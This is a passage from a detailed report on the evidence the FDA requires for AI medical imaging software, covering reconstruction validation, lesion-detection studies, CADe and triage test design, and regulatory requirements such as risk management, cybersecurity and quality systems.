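| Result | Lesions at least as visible in 123 of 124 cases; readers preferred the AI image in 99% of evaluations | Passed its targets for noise, visibility of small structures and sharpness |

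GE already had clearance for a version that worked on certain two-dimensional scans, and this submission extended it to other ways of collecting the data. The three radiologists compared AI and conventional images made from the same raw data. They judged the AI image equal or better for noise and sharpness in all 133 cases.

This comparison could show whether the network had hidden a lesion visible in the conventional image, but not whether a faster scan would have missed the lesion, because both images used the same measurements. GE tested the claim of shorter scans on 22 pairs, each with a short scan processed by AI and a longer scan without it. Readers rated the AI image equal or better in all 22, but they were judging image quality and did not have to find anything. None of the 133 cases came from a 7-tesla scanner, although the indications include GE's 7-tesla machines. For these, GE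 pointed to an earlier clearance of the same algorithm.

Subtle Medical's submission resembles that of the hypothetical start-up described earlier, which compared its network with a conventional filter. To pass the noise test, SubtleMR had to raise the average SNR in a chosen region by at least 5%, and ratings of the visibility of small structures could change by no more than half a point on average. The sharpening function had to improve structure thickness and edge sharpness in at least 90% of the test datasets.

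Slight blurring would achieve a 5% gain in SNR, so the main safeguard was the rating of small structures. Outsiders cannot judge how reliable that rating was without knowing the number of cases or readers, though the FDA reviewed a fuller submission than the public can see. Even so, the entrant does not appear to have faced more demanding testing than GE, although its claims were also narrower.

### Later versions

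In December 2025, GE obtained clearance for a version of AIR Recon DL with new networks for diffusion imaging, which measures how freely water moves through tissue. The FDA record includes a more direct test of whether a network erases faint features such as lesions. GE inserted small, faint synthetic objects into the raw data from four brain scans and reconstructed the images. The objects kept roughly the same contrast as with the previous version and stood out better from the noise. GE measured the objects' brightness but did not ask readers to find them. In the clinical part of the testing, a single radiologist reviewed 34 datasets and judged the images' diagnostic quality excellent. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists a further version cleared on 13 August 2026.

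In May 2023, the FDA cleared a version of Subtle Medical's SubtleMR with a new noise-reduction network. The company used the same test methods as before, according to the summary reproduced by Innolitics, and again did not publish the number of cases or readers. In February 2025, the FDA cleared its next product, SubtleHD, which covers all body parts. The main predicate was a competitor's product, SwiftMR from AIRS Medical.

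The FDA record for SubtleHD is much more detailed. The test images came from eight manufacturers' scanners and from patients aged 3 to 94, and more than a third of the data came from sources that had not supplied training data. The SNR now had to rise by at least 40% in at least 90% of the dataset. Subtle Medical also tested whether SubtleHD brought quick, low-quality scans closer to a reference image, and the result depended heavily on which reference was used.

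| Reference image | Pairs | Average change in PSNR | Average change in SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate standard scan | 97 | −0.31 dB (not significant) | +0.01 |
| The standard scan after SubtleHD had enhanced it | 97 | +0.58 dB | +0.02 |
| The scanner maker's AI reconstruction of the same raw data | 471 | +3.84 dB | +0.04 |

The company attributes the poor first result to patients moving between scans, which is plausible because even a slight shift creates large pixel differences. But the references that gave better results also have weaknesses. One was partly produced by the software under test, and the other is an AI image that the scanner maker's software produced from the same incomplete measurements. If those measurements miss a lesion, the reference will probably lack it too, and the score cannot reveal the loss.

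Subtle Medical also ran a reader study in which radiologists rated 205 pairs of images on a four-point scale without knowing which ones SubtleHD had enhanced. To pass on noise, overall quality and small structures, the enhanced images had to be either significantly better or "not statistically significantly different". This rule is lenient because a small or noisy study often misses a real difference. A non-inferiority test would be stricter, because the company would have to set the largest acceptable loss of quality in advance and then show that the true loss was smaller.

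### A lesion that disappears

Lost and invented features both result from the way reconstruction fills gaps in the data. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, describe MRI reconstruction as a search for the image m that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖d − Am‖² + λΨ(m)

Here d is the measured data, and Am is what the scanner would have measured if m were the true image, so the first term penalises images that don't match the measurements. Ψ penalises images that look implausible, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Experts specify what is plausible in older methods, while a neural network learns it from earlier scans.

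The scanner collects a quarter of the usual measurements at fourfold acceleration and an eighth at eightfold, so the image depends increasingly on patterns the network learned in training. In one example brain scan from Çukur and colleagues, a trained network suppressed artefacts better than the other methods but added a few subtle synthetic features.

Delfino and colleagues demonstrate the opposite error, in which a lesion disappears from the reconstructed image. They added a simulated lesion to a brain image from fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI data, and reconstructed the image with a conventional method and with a neural network. Both reconstructions showed the lesion at fourfold acceleration, but neither showed it at eightfold.

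The conventional method also lost the lesion, so the network was not responsible for the loss. But the conventional image at eightfold acceleration was so poor that a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, while the AI image looked good enough for diagnosis. A task-based test would have detected the error. RMSE did not, because the eightfold AI image without the lesion scored better than the fourfold conventional image that showed it.

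This example is a single simulated lesion, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often. Delfino and colleagues also cite a real patient, a 30-year-old man whose neural-network reconstructions showed hip cartilage damage that did not exist. They argue that neither more training data nor a different network design can eliminate this kind of instability.

### Liver lesions on CT

*Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases* (Jensen, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) tested AI reconstruction in 51 people with colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. Each person had a standard-dose scan with conventional reconstruction and a reduced-dose scan with AI reconstruction, both within one breath hold. Three radiologists then searched the images for lesions and rated image quality.

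The AI images scored slightly higher for quality than the standard-dose images, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.4. But the radiologists found 159 of 161 lesions (127 metastases and 34 benign) on the standard-dose images and only 136 on the AI images. Most of the gap came from lesions of half a centimetre or less, of which they found 63 of 65 on the standard-dose images and 47 on the AI images. The share of lesions they found and classified correctly also fell, from 80.1% to 67.1%.

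The reduced-dose scans used 65% less radiation. Because dose and reconstruction method changed together, as Delfino and colleagues acknowledge, the study does not show that the AI caused the losses. It does show that radiologists can prefer the images on which they miss more lesions.

Njølstad and colleagues separated the two effects. They scanned 44 people with known liver metastases at three doses and reconstructed every scan with both a conventional method and GE's neural network. Two radiologists looked for 348 lesions of up to 2 cm, and a lesion counted as detected if at least one of them found it.

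| Radiation dose | Found with conventional reconstruction | Found with AI reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 289 of 348 | 289 of 348 |
| Medium (about 54% of standard) | 222 of 348 | 227 of 348 |
| Low (about 36% of standard) | 201 of 348 | 205 of 348 |

On average, the network cut noise by 40% and raised the contrast-to-noise ratio by 67%, but it did not significantly improve detection at any dose. Lowering the dose reduced detection, especially for lesions of 1 cm or less. Readers found 185 of these 233 small lesions at the standard dose with conventional reconstruction, but only 128 at the medium dose with AI. This suggests that the lower dose also caused most of the losses in the study by Jensen and colleagues, although they used an older conventional method and doses so much higher that their reduced dose was close to the standard dose used by Njølstad and colleagues.

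AI reconstruction may still help when the dose stays the same. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* compared GE's network with the same type of conventional reconstruction at a single dose, and one of the two readers detected significantly more lesions with the network. The doubt is therefore about the more ambitious claim that AI can compensate for a large cut in radiation. Noise measurements and quality ratings would both have supported that claim in these patients, but the detection results contradicted it.

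### How researchers test brain MRI reconstruction

In August 2026, Mai and colleagues published a systematic review of how 263 studies evaluated AI and other accelerated reconstruction of brain MRI. Only 57 studies used human readers, and only 18 (6.8%) reported both a pixel-based metric and a reader assessment of the same data. None reported how closely such a metric tracked radiologists' diagnostic assessments of AI reconstructions, so the common assumption that a high score means a diagnostically adequate image is largely untested.

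The review also includes a calculation of how little PSNR changes when a lesion disappears. If the lesion fills a fraction f of the brain, and the average squared error inside it is r times the error elsewhere, the change is:

|ΔPSNR| = 10 log₁₀[1 + f(r − 1)]

A small stroke of 100 mm³, almost 6 mm across, fills about 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain. Even if the error is 100 times larger inside the lesion than elsewhere, PSNR changes by only about 0.03 dB. Researchers usually report PSNR to two decimal places, so the complete loss of a visible stroke would barely change the reported value.

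Agreement with the scanner's raw measurements, which developers sometimes cite as evidence that an image is faithful, cannot reveal an erased lesion or an invented blood vessel in the parts of the image that the network fills in. Mai and colleagues explain that the scanner did not measure those parts, so errors there leave the agreement unchanged. The check becomes less informative as acceleration increases, because more of the image is unmeasured.

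These findings concern published research, and companies may have given the FDA evidence that they never published. The counts are minimums because the reviewers took most categories from titles and abstracts. The PSNR figure is a calculation under stated assumptions, and the review does not estimate how often reconstruction software in hospitals loses a lesion.

In one of the included studies, two neuroradiologists compared a two-minute brain protocol, which used machine learning, with a ten-minute protocol in 66 paired examinations. They agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 and saw fewer motion artefacts on the faster scans. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The researchers thought that image quality and slice position had both contributed.

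### Whether the FDA could require task-based tests

Delfino and colleagues agree that task-based tests are particularly relevant to medical images but consider it too burdensome to require one for every use. Each test needs experts to establish the reference standard and several readers to interpret the images. The result may apply only to the scanner settings and software version tested, and it is often unknown whether it applies to other tasks. The FDA must also follow the "least burdensome" principle, under which it should ask only for the evidence it needs to make its decision.

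A rough calculation supports them. GE's study of AIR Recon DL divided the body into four areas, and the software's indications cover three magnetic field strengths. Testing just ten diagnostic questions per area at each field strength would require 120 reader studies, and GE might have to repeat many of them after a major change to the network.

However, this argument does not rule out testing a few difficult tasks. Testing could start with small, faint lesions, which disappeared first in the liver studies while larger ones mostly remained visible. If a company claims that its software allows a much lower dose or a much faster scan, the FDA could ask for a detection test on such lesions at the lowest dose or shortest scan time claimed. Passing would not prove that the software is safe for every use, and companies might tune their networks to the test, but the test would still catch failures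 that noise measurements and ratings miss.

A model observer, a program that tries to detect a specified lesion, can sometimes replace radiologists in such tests. Mai and colleagues found no study that used one, although their search terms did not target the method. To build one, researchers must describe both the lesion and the normal variation around it, which is hard for images that a network has partly filled in. Suitable data are also scarce, and none of the public datasets in the review combines raw MRI measurements with confirmed acute strokes or bleeding. Delfino and colleagues hope for validated metrics that could replace task-specific clinical tests, but they don't identify one that is ready.

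The 510(k) process makes it hard for the FDA to raise the standard for one product at a time. The FDA tries to ask for the same evidence for similar products, so a company whose predicate was cleared on phantom measurements and ratings can expect to submit much the same. If the FDA wanted detection tests for large reductions in dose or scan time, it could ask for them in guidance or add a special control for the whole device type, which would apply to both scanner makers and new entrants.

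## What must be shown for software that triages, detects or diagnoses?

Companies can check the results of software that looks for disease case by case, because each patient either has the condition or does not. They therefore have to count right and wrong answers, which makers of enhancement software rarely do. Triage software (CADt) usually needs a standalone test, which measures the algorithm by itself, and evidence that its alerts are fast. Software that marks or assesses findings (CADe, CADx and CADe/x) usually also needs a reader study, which measures how doctors perform on the same cases with and without the software.

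The FDA gives its most detailed advice in two companion documents, both still current. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) deals mainly with standalone tests, and *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) deals mainly with reader studies. Both formally apply only to CADe, but Innolitics reports that the FDA has referred it to the guidance on standalone tests for products outside that scope.

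### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. A doctor who receives an alert needs a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it.

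Predictive values depend on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the patients scanned:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity analyses scans from 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have the condition. It flags 18 of the 20 patients who have it, but also 98 of the 980 who don't. Only 18 of the 116 alerts are correct, so the PPV is about 16%. The NPV is 99.8%, but software that never flagged anybody would reach 98%.

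Most algorithms produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which the software flags an image. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Aidoc, for example, tested five settings for abdominal abscesses in a triage product that the FDA cleared in January 2026. The most sensitive setting caught 99.3% of abscesses with a specificity of 87.2%, while the strictest caught 94.2% with a specificity of 98.6%, according to the summary published by the FDA.

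The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Because the AUC covers every threshold and a hospital uses only one, the FDA recommends that reader studies also report sensitivity and specificity. These figures should come from a decision the doctor actually makes, such as whether to recall a patient for more tests.

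An ordinary ROC curve also ignores location, so software could get credit for marking healthy tissue in a patient who has a tumour elsewhere. For CADe, companies can instead use a free-response ROC (FROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the average number of false marks per case. A lesion counts as detected only if the mark is in the right place.

### The standalone test

The company first locks the algorithm by fixing all its parameters and thresholds. It then runs the algorithm on scans kept separate from the training data. The FDA suggests collecting scans from consecutive eligible patients at each hospital, which prevents a company from leaving out awkward cases. A company may add patients with the disease, or cases that doctors find difficult, but it should not select cases according to how well the software handles them.

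Each case needs a reference standard, which may be a biopsy, a laboratory test, a later scan or the judgment of a panel of doctors. The company has to explain in advance how it will settle disagreements within the panel, and panel members should not also be readers in the reader study. Even a careful reference standard can be wrong. For instance, if nobody follows up patients whose first scan looked normal, the study will count some early cancers as healthy cases and the software's correct detections of them as false positives.

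Testing software that marks locations also requires a rule for deciding whether a mark counts as finding a lesion. One option is to divide the area where the mark and the true lesion overlap by the total area they cover together, and to count the lesion as found if the result exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold makes the same marks look more accurate, so the FDA recommends showing how the results change with the threshold.

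An overall score can hide poor performance on one type of scanner or in one group of patients. The company therefore breaks down its results by factors likely to affect accuracy, such as lesion size, scanner model and scanning protocol. It also describes the hospitals and the patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity. The special controls for CADe and CADt require enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each. If the scans come from abroad, the FDA expects the company to explain why they reflect US patients and medical practice.

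Reusing test scans for the next version of an algorithm is risky because developers who see the results will tend to keep the changes that raised the score. This gradually tunes the algorithm to those scans, even if nobody trains on them. The FDA therefore encourages companies to collect new cases for a new or retrained algorithm. Companies that want to reuse data should draw cases at random from a growing collection, limit how often they use each one, log every access and let developers see only summary results.

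### How many scans a test needs

Aidoc has set 80% as its goal for both sensitivity and specificity in more than one triage submission, including one reproduced by Innolitics. An illustrative calculation shows how many scans such a goal requires. Suppose that a company wants to show that sensitivity is above 80% (p₀), that the true value is 90% (p₁), and that it wants an 80% chance of success with a two-sided significance level of 5%. A standard approximation for the number of patients with the condition is:

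n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

n = [1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.3]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 108

At a prevalence of 2%, the company would have to collect about 5,400 consecutive scans to find 108 patients with the condition, and it would need a reference standard for all 5,400. The FDA permits enrichment, in which the company instead searches hospital archives for positive cases and needs only 108 of them and a similar number of negative ones.

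Enrichment has two drawbacks. The company has to calculate the predictive values from an assumed prevalence instead of reading them directly from the test. The positive cases may also be easier than those in daily practice, for example if hospitals find them by searching old reports for clear diagnoses.

These numbers don't account for subgroups. If the 108 positive scans come equally from four manufacturers' machines, each manufacturer has only 27. Software that detects 24 of the 27 has an observed sensitivity of 89%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 96%, so the software could still have a serious weakness on that manufacturer's machines. Proving more than 80% sensitivity separately for all four would take 432 positive cases, or about 21,600 consecutive scans. The FDA does not expect this unless the company makes a specific claim about a subgroup.

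### The reader study

A common design is the crossover study, which suits software that doctors consult while they read:

1. The company recruits doctors who resemble the intended users and trains them on practice cases that are not in the test.
2. Each doctor reads half of the cases with the software and half without it, in random order.
3. At least four weeks later, when memories of the images have faded, the doctor reads all the cases again with the two halves swapped.
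4. For every case, the doctor makes the decision that he or she would make in practice and then gives a finer rating, for example from 0 to 100.
5. The company compares the answers with the reference standard, calculates each doctor's AUC with and without the software, and averages the differences.

The final analysis has to treat both the readers and the cases as samples. With 20 doctors and 240 cases, there are 4,800 pairs of readings, but these are not 4,800 independent pieces of evidence. One unusually weak reader affects 240 pairs, and one unusually easy case affects 20. In simplified form, for r readers and c cases:

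variance of the average gain ≈ V₁ ÷ r + V₂ ÷ c + V₃ ÷ (r × c)

V₁ measures how much the benefit varies between doctors, V₂ how much between cases, and V₃ the remaining variation. Recruiting more doctors reduces the first and last terms but not the uncertainty from having a small set of cases. A multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis estimates all these sources of variation, so its conclusion applies to similar doctors and patients, not only those in the study.

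If doctors will use the software only after finishing their own reading, the company can have them read each image without the software and then with it in a single session. This is quicker, and the doctor's judgement varies less between the two readings. But the doctor gets extra time with each image and may be careless in the first reading, knowing that help is coming. The QuantX study described earlier had the same weakness. As one remedy, the FDA suggests withholding the software's output for a random selection of cases and not telling the doctor which ones until after the first reading.

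Both kinds of study usually take place outside normal care. Doctors know that no patient depends on their answers, and they may suspect disease more readily once they notice how many of the cases show it. A trial in daily practice would avoid these problems, but for a rare disease it could require an impractical number of patients.

### When a company can skip the reader study

CADe makers do not always need a reader study to show that their software helps readers. Under the regulation, whose text Innolitics reproduces, testing can include standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, "as applicable".

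The main alternative is a direct comparison with the predicate. The FDA may accept standalone results if the company runs both programs on the same scans and the new one finds more lesions without more false marks, or makes fewer false marks without missing more lesions. The two programs must also mark mostly the same places, because programs with equal sensitivity may find different lesions, which could affect how much they help a radiologist.

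The FDA considers this route most likely to work when a company updates its own product. An entrant rarely has access to a competitor's algorithm, and the agency warns that comparing results from separate studies can be extremely difficult because the cases and scoring methods differ. A company's first CADe product is therefore likely to need a reader study, while later versions may not. This favours companies that already have a cleared product, whether or not they make scanners.

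### CuraRad-ICH

According to RAPS, the evidence for triage software consists mainly of standalone accuracy and time to notification, which is how long the software takes to send an alert after receiving a scan.

In April 2020 the FDA cleared CuraRad-ICH, software from the Seattle company CuraCloud that flags CT scans for possible bleeding inside the skull. According to the summary reproduced in Innolitics' *CuraRad-ICH*, the software was tested on 388 past scans, 213 with bleeding and 175 without. Sensitivity was 90.6% (95% confidence interval 85.9% to 94.2%) and specificity was 93.1% (88.3% to 96.4%). The scans came from an unusually broad set of 296 facilities in 48 states, but CuraCloud could not compare individual sites because there was little more than one scan per facility.

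More than half of the test patients had bleeding, so CuraCloud also estimated the PPV at more realistic prevalences. It was 70% if 15% of patients have bleeding, but only 11.8% if 1% do. At the lower rate, about seven of every eight alerts would be false.

CuraCloud found no statistically significant differences between scanner manufacturers, but the public summary gives no figures for them. The results by slice thickness appear to contain an error. The summary reports a specificity of 98.7% for slices up to 4 mm and 93% for thicker ones, which doesn't fit the overall figure of 93.1%. A specificity of 98.7% requires at least 75 scans, and with 93% on the other 100, the overall specificity would be above 95%. The predictive values given for the test set itself also don't match its sensitivity and specificity. These may be typing errors that the FDA resolved from the full submission, but the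 public can't tell which figures are right.

CuraRad-ICH took 43 seconds on average to process a scan, and just over five minutes at most. A fast alert does little for a patient unless the scan would otherwise have waited in the radiologist's backlog. When the backlog is long, each false alarm delays another patient. A company would have to measure how soon doctors open scans with and without alerts to find out how much time the software saves. The public summary for CuraRad-ICH doesn't include this comparison.

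### MammoScreen 2.0

Therapixel's MammoScreen 2.0, which the FDA cleared in November 2021, marks suspicious areas on mammograms and scores them from one to ten. Because the software is a CADe/x product, Therapixel had to show that it helps radiologists. The company ran two crossover reader studies, one for 2D and one for 3D mammograms, each with an enriched set of 240 cases. Innolitics' *MammoScreen 2.0* reproduces the results.

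| | 2D mammograms | 3D mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 14 | 20 |
| Average AUC without the software | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Average AUC with the software | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| AUC of the software alone | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The gain of 0.04 for 3D mammograms means that, given one random case with cancer and one without, radiologists would rate the cancer as more suspicious about 83 times in 100 instead of 79. This improvement is modest and similar to the one in the QuantX study. It does not measure how many more cancers radiologists would find in ordinary screening or how many healthy women they would recall. The public summary omits sensitivity, specificity, confidence intervals, the number of cancers and the method for confirming them.

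On 3D mammograms, radiologists using the software did no better than the software alone. The difference of 0.01 is too small to show that the software was better, but it suggests that doctors don't always benefit fully from correct output. This is a good reason to require a reader study for software that influences a diagnosis, because a standalone test can't measure how much doctors benefit.

Therapixel had run the 2D reader study on version 1.0. For version 2.0, it supplied standalone tests showing that the new algorithm was not inferior to the old one on 2D images. It needed a new reader study only for 3D mammograms, which version 1.0 could not process. Therapixel thus had the advantage that the FDA's CADe guidance gives to companies with an earlier version of their own.

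### Whether foundation models have changed the tests

DeepHealth's Chest XRay, the foundation-model product that the FDA cleared in September 2026, marks lung nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and abnormalities in the central chest and the space around the lungs. DeepHealth says the product is one of the first foundation-model products for chest X-rays, as Hall (2026) reports in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*.

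Neither Hall nor Imaging Technology News gives the design or results of the tests. DeepHealth says European customers use the same underlying model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year, but this shows wide use, not accuracy. Because Chest XRay is a CADe product, DeepHealth still had to provide evidence that it improves readers' performance.

ChestView US, which the FDA cleared in February 2025, gives some idea of what that evidence may look like. It marks the same four categories. BioWorld reported in March 2026 that DeepHealth's parent company, RadNet, had bought its maker, Gleamer, for up to €230 million. Chest XRay may therefore be ChestView's successor, although this is only an inference.

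Gleamer's predicate marked two abnormalities of the aorta, so the two programs had no findings in common to compare. Gleamer ran a standalone test on 3,884 chest X-ray cases and a reader study on 240 cases. The standalone AUCs ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, according to the FDA. In the reader study, the software raised the AUC by 0.158 for emergency doctors but by only 0.057 for radiologists, according to Innolitics. The choice of readers can therefore greatly affect the result, and a large benefit for emergency doctors is weak evidence of how much specialists would benefit.

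Public evidence on foundation models is better for triage. Aidoc's product from January 2026, BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body, uses a locked algorithm adapted from a foundation model to flag eleven conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fractures. The table compares its test with those of CuraRad-ICH and an older Aidoc product for collapsed lungs, whose results come from RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*.

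| | CuraRad-ICH | BriefCase for collapsed lung | BriefCase CARE for body CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions flagged | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Test cases | 388 | 619 | 280 per condition |
| Positive cases | 213 | 139 | 139 to 154 per condition |
| Sensitivity | 90.6% | 94.2% | 94.0% to 99.3% |
| Specificity | 93.1% | 90.8% | 95.7% to 99.3% |
| Average time | 43 seconds (processing) | 13.1 seconds (notification) | 45 seconds (notification) |

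The method is essentially the same. Aidoc tested its software on past scans from six US sites, and three senior radiologists provided the reference standard. It aimed for an AUC above 0.95 and for sensitivity and specificity above 80%, and met these goals for all eleven conditions. Innolitics has the record of a second Aidoc clearance based on a foundation model, which covers four other conditions, with the same goals and again 280 cases for each condition.

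Eleven separate sets of 280 cases would take 3,080 scans, but Aidoc needed only 1,769 because the same scan could be used in the tests for more than one condition. The company also had to prepare only one submission instead of eleven.

Testing each condition separately does not show how often the software raises a false alarm of any kind, which a radiologist would notice more than any of the eleven specificities. Each specificity looks excellent, but the small error rates add up. If the software checked a scan for all eleven conditions and its errors were independent, about 24% of patients with none of the conditions would get at least one false flag. The true figure is probably lower, because errors tend to occur in the same difficult scans and some checks may not apply to every scan. Aidoc could measure it by running the software on consecutive patients and counting those with any false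 flag, but the FDA's public summary has no such result.

Foundation models also make it harder to keep test data separate from training data, because a company that adapts somebody else's model may not know every image it was trained on. Aidoc says its test cases came from a different time or hospital than its training cases, and that it kept the test cases from its developers. Test scans from public collections are a particular risk. In a submission for another chest X-ray CADe product, described by Innolitics, some of the 3,000 scans in the standalone test came from a National Institutes of Health dataset. If anyone can download that dataset, a broadly trained model might already have learned from the same scans. The FDA plans to explore ways of marking the devices on its public list that use foundation models. That would make it easier to check how companies deal with this problem.

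## What does it take to turn a research model into a product ready for submission?

Suppose the start-up with the noise-removing network for brain MRI began as a university research group. It has a trained network, several thousand lines of code and a published paper with good results on scans from two hospitals. Because the FDA reviews a product rather than an experiment, the group has more to do before it can submit. It has to decide exactly what the product is for, write down what the software must do, work out how the software could harm a patient and test the version it will sell. It also has to protect the software against hackers, write instructions for users and have a working quality system.

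### Requirements and design controls

The first step is to define the indications for use. A paper can be titled "MRI denoising", but the product needs something closer to "noise reduction in brain images of adults from the listed MRI scanners". Each extra body part, age group or scanner means more testing, so a small company has good reason to start with narrow indications.

The company then develops the product under design controls, the part of the quality rules that governs development. It turns users' needs into testable written requirements, called design inputs. The code, the network's weights and the labelling are design outputs. Verification checks that the outputs meet the inputs, for example that the software processes a scan within two minutes. Validation checks that the finished product suits its users and intended use. The company also reviews the design at planned stages and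 approves later changes before making them.

AI researchers often use "validation" for the data on which they tune a model, but the FDA counts tuning as part of development. In its draft guidance on submissions for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the agency asks companies not to use the word for tuning data. A paper's "validation accuracy" may therefore not be evidence of validation in the FDA's sense.

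Research groups tend to write the code first and seldom write formal requirements. The start-up has to reconstruct the requirements, and it may find it quicker to rewrite parts of the code than to document what a former student wrote.

### Risk analysis and software development

Most companies analyse risk according to ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices. The company lists each hazard, the chain of events that could lead to harm, and how serious and how likely that harm would be. It reduces unacceptable risks by changing the design if it can, then by adding safeguards such as automatic checks, and only as a last resort by warning users. It then judges whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and revises the analysis as it learns more after the product goes on sale.

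For AI products, the FDA also recommends AAMI CR34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The agency is particularly concerned about risks from missing or unclear information. For instance, a radiologist who does not know that software has altered an image may trust its fine detail too much.

IEC 62304 is the corresponding standard for developing and maintaining medical software. The company plans the work, writes software requirements, designs the structure of the program, tests the parts and then the whole, controls versions and tracks faults until it resolves them. In the 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, the amount of work depends on whether a software failure could cause no injury (class A), minor injury (class B), or serious injury or death (class C). The company must also identify components that it did not develop under the standard, such as an open-source library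 for running neural networks, and check their known faults. That edition has no rules for collecting training data or training a network, so it covers only part of what an AI company does.

Both standards are voluntary, but the FDA recognises them, and a company that follows them does not have to invent and defend its own process. The submission includes a software description, test results and a risk management file, which consists of a plan, an assessment and a report.

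The submission also includes a version history. If the company tested one version and will sell another, it has to explain the differences and their possible effect on safety. Retraining the network on a few hundred new scans after the final test would be routine in research, but here it would mean that the company had tested a different product from the one it plans to sell.

### Cybersecurity

Some cybersecurity requirements are in the law itself. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Imaging software on a hospital network will usually qualify. The company must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, have processes that keep the product reasonably secure, and provide a software bill of materials.

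A software bill of materials lists every component in the product, both commercial and open-source. For the start-up, it would include the neural network library, the code that opens image files and the many smaller packages they depend on. If somebody discovers a flaw in one of them, the company can check the list to see whether its product is affected. Research code often downloads the latest version of each package automatically, so the group may first have to find out what its program contains.

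The FDA's final guidance (2026) explains how to document a product's cybersecurity. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) lists the main elements, including threat modelling (a systematic look at who could attack the product and how), a description of the security architecture, and security testing. The FDA issued this version of the guidance in February 2026 to match its new quality rule and added no new technical requirements. According to DLA Piper (2026), the agency used its procedure for minor changes.

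AI adds security threats, because an attacker could slip false examples into the training data or alter an image slightly so that the network misreads it. In its 2025 draft, the FDA asks for at least fuzz testing, in which the company feeds the software malformed files to see whether it fails safely, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in.

### Usability and labelling

A product can pass every technical test and still cause harm because people misunderstand it. If a user's mistake could cause serious harm, the company runs human factors validation, in which observers record the errors that representative users make with the finished product. Otherwise, the FDA suggests that a simpler usability test can show whether users notice, understand and correctly apply the information on the screen. The start-up might test whether radiologists can tell the processed image from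 the original and switch between the two. This test is separate from any reader study.

Labelling includes the instructions and other written material that come with the product. For an AI device, the FDA recommends that it cover:

- the use of AI and what the output means;
- compatible scanners and scan settings;
- the source, size and make-up of the training and test data;
- performance with confidence intervals, overall and in important subgroups;
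- known limitations, such as a disease that was rare in the training data;
- installation and any checks that the hospital must perform.

The FDA proposes a "model card", a short standard summary of a model, as one optional way to present this information. A good research paper should include much of it, though papers often leave out the scanner models or the confidence intervals.

### The quality system

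The quality system is the set of procedures and records a company uses to control its work. It is the part of a start-up's work that least resembles research, because it covers the whole company and continues for as long as the product is on the market.

The Quality Management System Regulation took effect on 2 February 2026. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, it makes the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers, part of US law. The regulation adds a few provisions to fit the standard with other US law, and it replaces a rule that spelled out its own requirements in detail. Later revisions to ISO 13485 won't change the US rule unless the FDA amends it.

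The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar. RAPS's *FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2-year transition* reports an agency spokesperson's statement that the new rule makes risk management more explicit without adding requirements. For a company that already followed the old rule, the change therefore mostly affects structure and paperwork. A newcomer benefits because it can use one system for the United States and other countries that use ISO 13485.

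The company does not need an ISO 13485 certificate, and having one does not exempt it from FDA inspection, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* questions and answers. It can read the standard online for free. When it starts selling, a small software company should have at least the following in place:

- procedures and records for design, risk management and software testing;
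- control of suppliers, such as firms that label training scans or host the software;
- control of changes and a record of which version each customer has;
- a way to receive complaints, investigate them and correct the causes;
- procedures for reporting deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and for handling recalls;
- regular management reviews and internal audits.

The company has to register and list the product and give it a unique device identifier, a code that shows the product and version. In a company of five people, one person can do several of these jobs. But under ISO 13485, auditors may not audit their own work, so a very small company may have to hire an outside auditor.

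Some of the system has to exist much earlier, because design controls apply even to a device that a company makes for a clinical study under an investigational device exemption. Design controls are also hard to add at the end, because a company cannot honestly document design reviews that it did not hold.

The FDA generally does not check compliance with the quality rule when it reviews a 510(k). A company could thus get clearance with a quality system that it has documented but mostly doesn't follow, and the FDA might discover this only at an inspection. Under the new inspection method, investigators start with the risk management file, according to FDA Law Blog's *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR*. A baseline inspection covers all the applicable parts of six areas, from design to purchasing. Investigators may now also read internal audits, supplier audits and management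 reviews, which the old rule shielded. The blog's lawyers wonder whether companies will write less candid audit reports in response.

### The draft guidance on AI devices

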